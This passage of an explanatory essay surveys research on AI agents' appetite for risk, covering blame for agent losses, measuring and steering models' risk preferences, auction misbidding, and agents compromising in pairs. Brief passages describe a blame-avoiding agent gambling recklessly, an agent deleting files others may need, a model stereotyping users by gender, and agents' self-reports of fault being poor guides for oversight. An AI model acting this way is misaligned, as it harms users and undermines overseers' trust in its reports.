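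Software now makes some of these decisions. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that Claude Code starts interactive sessions in a mode where a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, approves actions in place of the user. This spares people many questions about routine steps. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that most agent actions are low-risk and only a tiny fraction are irreversible. If a classifier can reliably identify the irreversible ones, users could give them more attention.

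Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that a developer could try to avoid legal liability by having users approve an agent's plans at the last second. Such approval means little unless the user has enough time and information to judge the plan. Otherwise, the user becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a decision the agent effectively made.

### Should a company allow for blame?

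People judge a machine's failed gamble more harshly than a person's, at least in the tsunami experiment and some similar ones. A company might therefore multiply each loss its agent causes by a factor k. The cheaper supplier is then worth 0.95 × 120 − k × 0.05 × 200 = 114 − 10k dollars. This falls below the dependable supplier's $100 once k is above 1.4, so a fairly small extra weight on the agent's losses rules out the gamble.

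The Copenhagen hospital staff accepted about 1.7 times as many errors from humans as from AI, and the South Koreans accepted about 4.5 times as many road deaths from human drivers as from self-driving cars. Using either ratio as k would rule out the cheaper supplier. But that use is an assumption, because the surveys measured how often people would accept a harm, not how much worse the same harm is when a machine causes it.

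The two quantities differ even in the supplier example. If k is 1, the cheaper supplier is worth choosing if it fails less than 6.25% of the time. For that limit to be 4.5 times stricter, k would have to be 6.6. A survey about road deaths is also weak evidence of how people would react to a lost delivery.

Blame can still cost the company money. A k of 1.4 is equivalent to an extra cost of $80 for each failure. If lawsuits and lost customers cost the company more than $80 per failed order, the gamble loses money on average for the shop and the company combined. But if the company refuses the gamble to protect itself, the shop gives up an average of $4 an order. An owner who understands the odds and wants to gamble might reasonably object, or prefer to pay the company a small fee to cover the expected cost of complaints.

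Avoiding blame is also different from avoiding risk. *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* predicts that, because people who choose for others may be blamed for a bad result, they will prefer a sure gain to a risky one but take risks to avoid a sure loss. An agent designed to avoid blame might likewise choose safe options when things are going well, but gamble recklessly when the only alternative is a sure loss that would anger its user.

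A company could reduce blame without changing which risks its agent takes. Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend publishing each agent's track record, letting users choose among levels of risk, and stating in advance who is responsible for what. If the company still expects blame to hurt it, it should estimate that harm separately from the harm to users. It could then lower the estimate if complaints are rarer than it expected, so that the agent doesn't stay too cautious.

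## Can an AI agent's appetite for risk be measured and set?

Researchers can infer a language model's attitude to risk from its choices between gambles, and they can shift that attitude with instructions or training. They know much less about whether the attitude lasts through a long real-world task.

### Inferring an attitude from choices

Suppose a researcher offers a model a choice between $30 for certain and a 50% chance of $100. The gamble is worth $50 on average, so a model that takes the $30 looks risk-averse. To estimate how risk-averse it is, the researcher might assume that it chooses as if x dollars were worth x^α.

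| | Value of $30 | Value of the gamble | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 30 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | Gamble |
| α = ½ | √30 = 5.5 | 0.5 × √100 = 5 | $30 |

The predicted choice switches from the $30 to the gamble when α rises above about 0.58, so one choice of the $30 shows only that α is probably lower than that. Choices between many other pairs narrow the range. If the best estimate is ½, the gamble is worth the same to the model as $25 for certain, an amount economists call the certainty equivalent. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies a model as risk-averse if its certainty equivalent is below the gamble's average value.

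The researcher then has to check the estimate against new choices. A model with an α of ½ should gamble if the certain sum drops to $20. If it often takes the $20 instead, the formula describes its choices badly.

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, ran this check on six small open models, using thousands of randomly generated pairs and ten kinds of formula. Random guessing would predict about 50% of new choices correctly. The best formula predicted 94% for a Llama model tuned to follow instructions but only 60% for a small reasoning model, so a single number for the reasoning model's risk attitude would mean very little.

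A formula can predict choices well without distinguishing between two motives for caution. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) points out that someone may take a certain sum over a gamble because she dislikes risk or because she has little use for more money. A model that is cautious with dollars may therefore not be cautious with computing time or lives.

### One attitude across three jobs

A lottery comes with stated odds, but in most jobs an agent has to judge the danger itself. A bold decision may then mean either that the agent underestimated the danger or that it was willing to accept the risk. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tried to separate these explanations. They gave six models and 100 people three simulated jobs: flying a drone past obstacles in unpredictable wind, deciding how urgently a patient needs treatment,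 and dividing money among three investments.

In each job, the model or person rated the danger from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the decisions into five levels, from cautious to bold, and estimated how bold each model was at each danger rating. They averaged these estimates over the whole danger scale to rank the models.

| Model (1 = most cautious, 6 = boldest) | Patient | Investment | Drone |
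|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3 Max | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Without Grok 4, the other five models rank in the same order of boldness in all three jobs. The probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 14,400, or at most 1 in 2,400 after allowing for the choice of which model to exclude. Grok 4 was the boldest drone pilot but the most cautious in the other two jobs. It was also inconsistent within a job. When it gave patients similar danger ratings, it made its most common decision only 66% of the time, compared with 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

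How much more cautious the models became as their danger ratings rose, relative to one another, changed across jobs. A company could therefore learn from one job which model tends to be bolder, but not how strongly each will react to danger in another job.

The consistent ranking may partly reflect how models rate danger, not just how much of it they accept. The method compares decisions at the same *reported* danger, so a model that habitually gives high ratings will look bold. If it rates a patient at 70 where another model says 50, and both assign the same urgency, it appears to accept more danger. That habit could easily carry over from one job to the next and keep the ranking consistent. The drone measure is also flawed because it counts moves up or down as caution, although the wind pushes the drone left or right. Grok 4's reversal may be due more to that measure than to Grok 4's appetite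 for risk.

The models also clustered near the middle of the human range, which ran from very cautious to very bold, so a user at either extreme may not find a ready-made model that matches their appetite for risk. Sun and colleagues suspect that training on feedback from many people averages out the differences between them, but they did not test this.

### Instructions and training

Telling a model to be bold or cautious greatly changes its questionnaire scores. One model that Wang and colleagues tested scored 23 by default on a financial risk scale where 33 or more is high and 18 or less is low. It scored 45 when told to play someone who embraces risk, and 16 when told to play someone who avoids it.

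Getting a model to a chosen point in between is harder. The researchers used a target formula to choose between gambles and put up to 40 of these choices in the prompt as examples. The models did not get better at choosing according to the formula.

Training worked much better. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the target's choices, while direct preference optimisation teaches it to favour the target's choice over the rejected one. The table shows how often the instruction-tuned Llama model agreed with the target on new pairs. The highest possible agreement is below 100% because the target's choices were partly random.

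| Target attitude | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimisation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly risk-averse | 83.5% | 92.8% | 96.8% |
| Strongly risk-averse | 68.0% | 90.9% | 98.6% |
| Risk-seeking | 92.3% | 98.3% | 99.9% |

A model could score well on the risk-seeking target by nearly always picking the option with the largest prize, so the high score there is less impressive.

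Such training need not damage a model's other abilities. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, trained two small models to match the risk attitudes of invented people, and the models' scores on a broad test of academic knowledge stayed the same (68% for one and 62% for the other). But the training changed the models' risk attitudes only a little. For people who should be bold about both gains and losses, the weight on losses fell from 0.42 to 0.16 in one model and only from 1.03 to 0.98 in the other. Attitudes to gains hardly moved in either model, and a stronger change might do more harm to other abilities.

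The same experiment shows a danger in letting an agent guess its user's attitude to risk from a profile. Before training, one model classed 94.5% of the women as risk-averse but only 24.5% of the men. Liu, Yang and Tam used the models' own classifications as the training targets, so the training could only reinforce any stereotypes in them.

### When an instruction about risk makes decisions worse

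An agent may also apply an instruction about risk to a decision that risk tolerance shouldn't affect. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, however cautious or bold you are. If it is worth $30 and the best rival bid is $28, bidding $30 earns you $2. An agent told to be cautious might bid $25 for you instead and earn nothing. The lower bid doesn't protect you, because with a bid of $30 you never pay more than the item is worth.

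In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had four older models bid in such auctions. Without instructions about risk, the models bid $2.67 too little on average. When told that they would pay only $4 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10, the models bid $4.71 too little. Raising the $4 to $6, to make the models risk-seeking, led Claude 3.5 Haiku to bid $8.40 too much on average but affected the others less.

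The instruction to be cautious did even more damage when the models ranked schools for a student. An honest ranking was the best strategy under the task's rules, but the instruction raised the share of school pairs in the wrong order from 4.2% to about 19%.

The models' written plans were a poor guide to their bids. The risk-seeking instruction raised the share of plans with aggressive language from 6% to 66%, but the average size of the bidding errors did not change significantly. Explaining the rules helped more than telling the models to seek risk. When the researchers told them that a bid determines whether they win, not what they pay, the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Newer models that already bid almost perfectly have less to gain from such help.

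### Two agents sharing one risk

An agent's appetite for risk may also change when it works with another agent. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared 800 agents with 764 people in a game with nine numbered locations. Higher-numbered locations offered larger rewards but a greater risk of a costly attack by a predator. Participants played first alone and then in pairs. Each partner chose a location, the midpoint of their choices determined the result, and they split it equally.

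All the agents ran on the same Llama model, with instructions that made them cautious, neutral or bold. Playing alone, cautious agents chose location 3.1 on average and bold ones chose 7.2. When a cautious agent was paired with a bold one, the average choice was 5.7, somewhat bolder than the midpoint of 5.1. Both partners compromised, but the more cautious partner moved further in pairs of agents, while the bolder one did in pairs of people.

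This compromise worked well in the game because the cautious agents had been giving up a lot of reward. But a user who chose a cautious agent because she dislikes risk might object if it followed a bolder partner.

People also tended to move closer when their partner had just done so. Agents showed no detectable sign of this, and they adjusted much less to the distance between partners. A person who makes a concession to an agent may therefore get nothing in return, although Okada and colleagues did not pair people with agents.

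After each round, participants divided the credit for a reward or the blame for an attack. Both people and agents claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, but this bias was less than half as large in agents (0.03 against 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1). After an attack, the partner who had chosen the riskier location accepted more of the blame. According to the fitted results, choosing a location four steps riskier than a partner's raised the share of the blame that people accepted by about 26 percentage points, and the share that agents accepted by about 14.

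People who gave more weight to their partner's results showed less bias. This link was weaker in agents, and it disappeared once the researchers accounted for the distance between partners. The researchers warn against relying on agents' self-reports to oversee them. An agent's account of who was at fault for a bad order may be of little use in predicting how it will choose next time.

### From gambles to long tasks

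The closest evidence on longer work comes from games with many rounds. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had models set a minimum price in 60 auctions and order newspapers for 30 days without knowing the demand. Risk-seeking instructions led to higher prices and larger orders. Risk-averse instructions reduced the orders but hardly changed the prices, apparently because the models already priced cautiously, so how much an instruction changes behavior can depend on the task.

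Training on gambles also transfers unevenly. Wang and colleagues found that it changed their models' answers about financial risks more than those about health, ethics or social life. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), one model, Gemma-4-31B, was trained on example choices. Its choices then matched the target attitude 98.5% of the time on the test most like its training, but only 35% of the time on a test labelled "lives".

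In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), greater shared risk generally made models more cautious, but the models adapted in different ways. A test at one level of risk could therefore fail to predict how an agent will behave at another.

Most of these tests also leave out the small, repeated risks of a long task. In the gambles that Wang and colleagues used, the chance of winning the larger prize was between 20% and 80%. An agent that accepts a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each of 100 steps has a 63% chance of making at least one. Its choices between those gambles may not show whether it would accept a 1% risk at each step.

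An agent doing real work also has to recognize when it is taking a risk. An agent that deletes old files to free up space may see this as routine, and caution won't help if it never considers that someone might need them. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* warns that answers about lotteries may not predict what agents do in such settings, and leaves the question to future research.

Before giving an agent a real job, a company could test whether the attitude to risk measured from its choices between gambles carries over to the work. The agent could run a simulated shop for several hundred orders, with suppliers whose true failure rates the company knows, and estimate those rates as it goes. If its estimates were accurate but it used risky suppliers more often than its choices between gambles predicted, the measured attitude would not have carried over. If its estimates were wrong, it would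 need better information about suppliers before anyone adjusted its appetite for risk.
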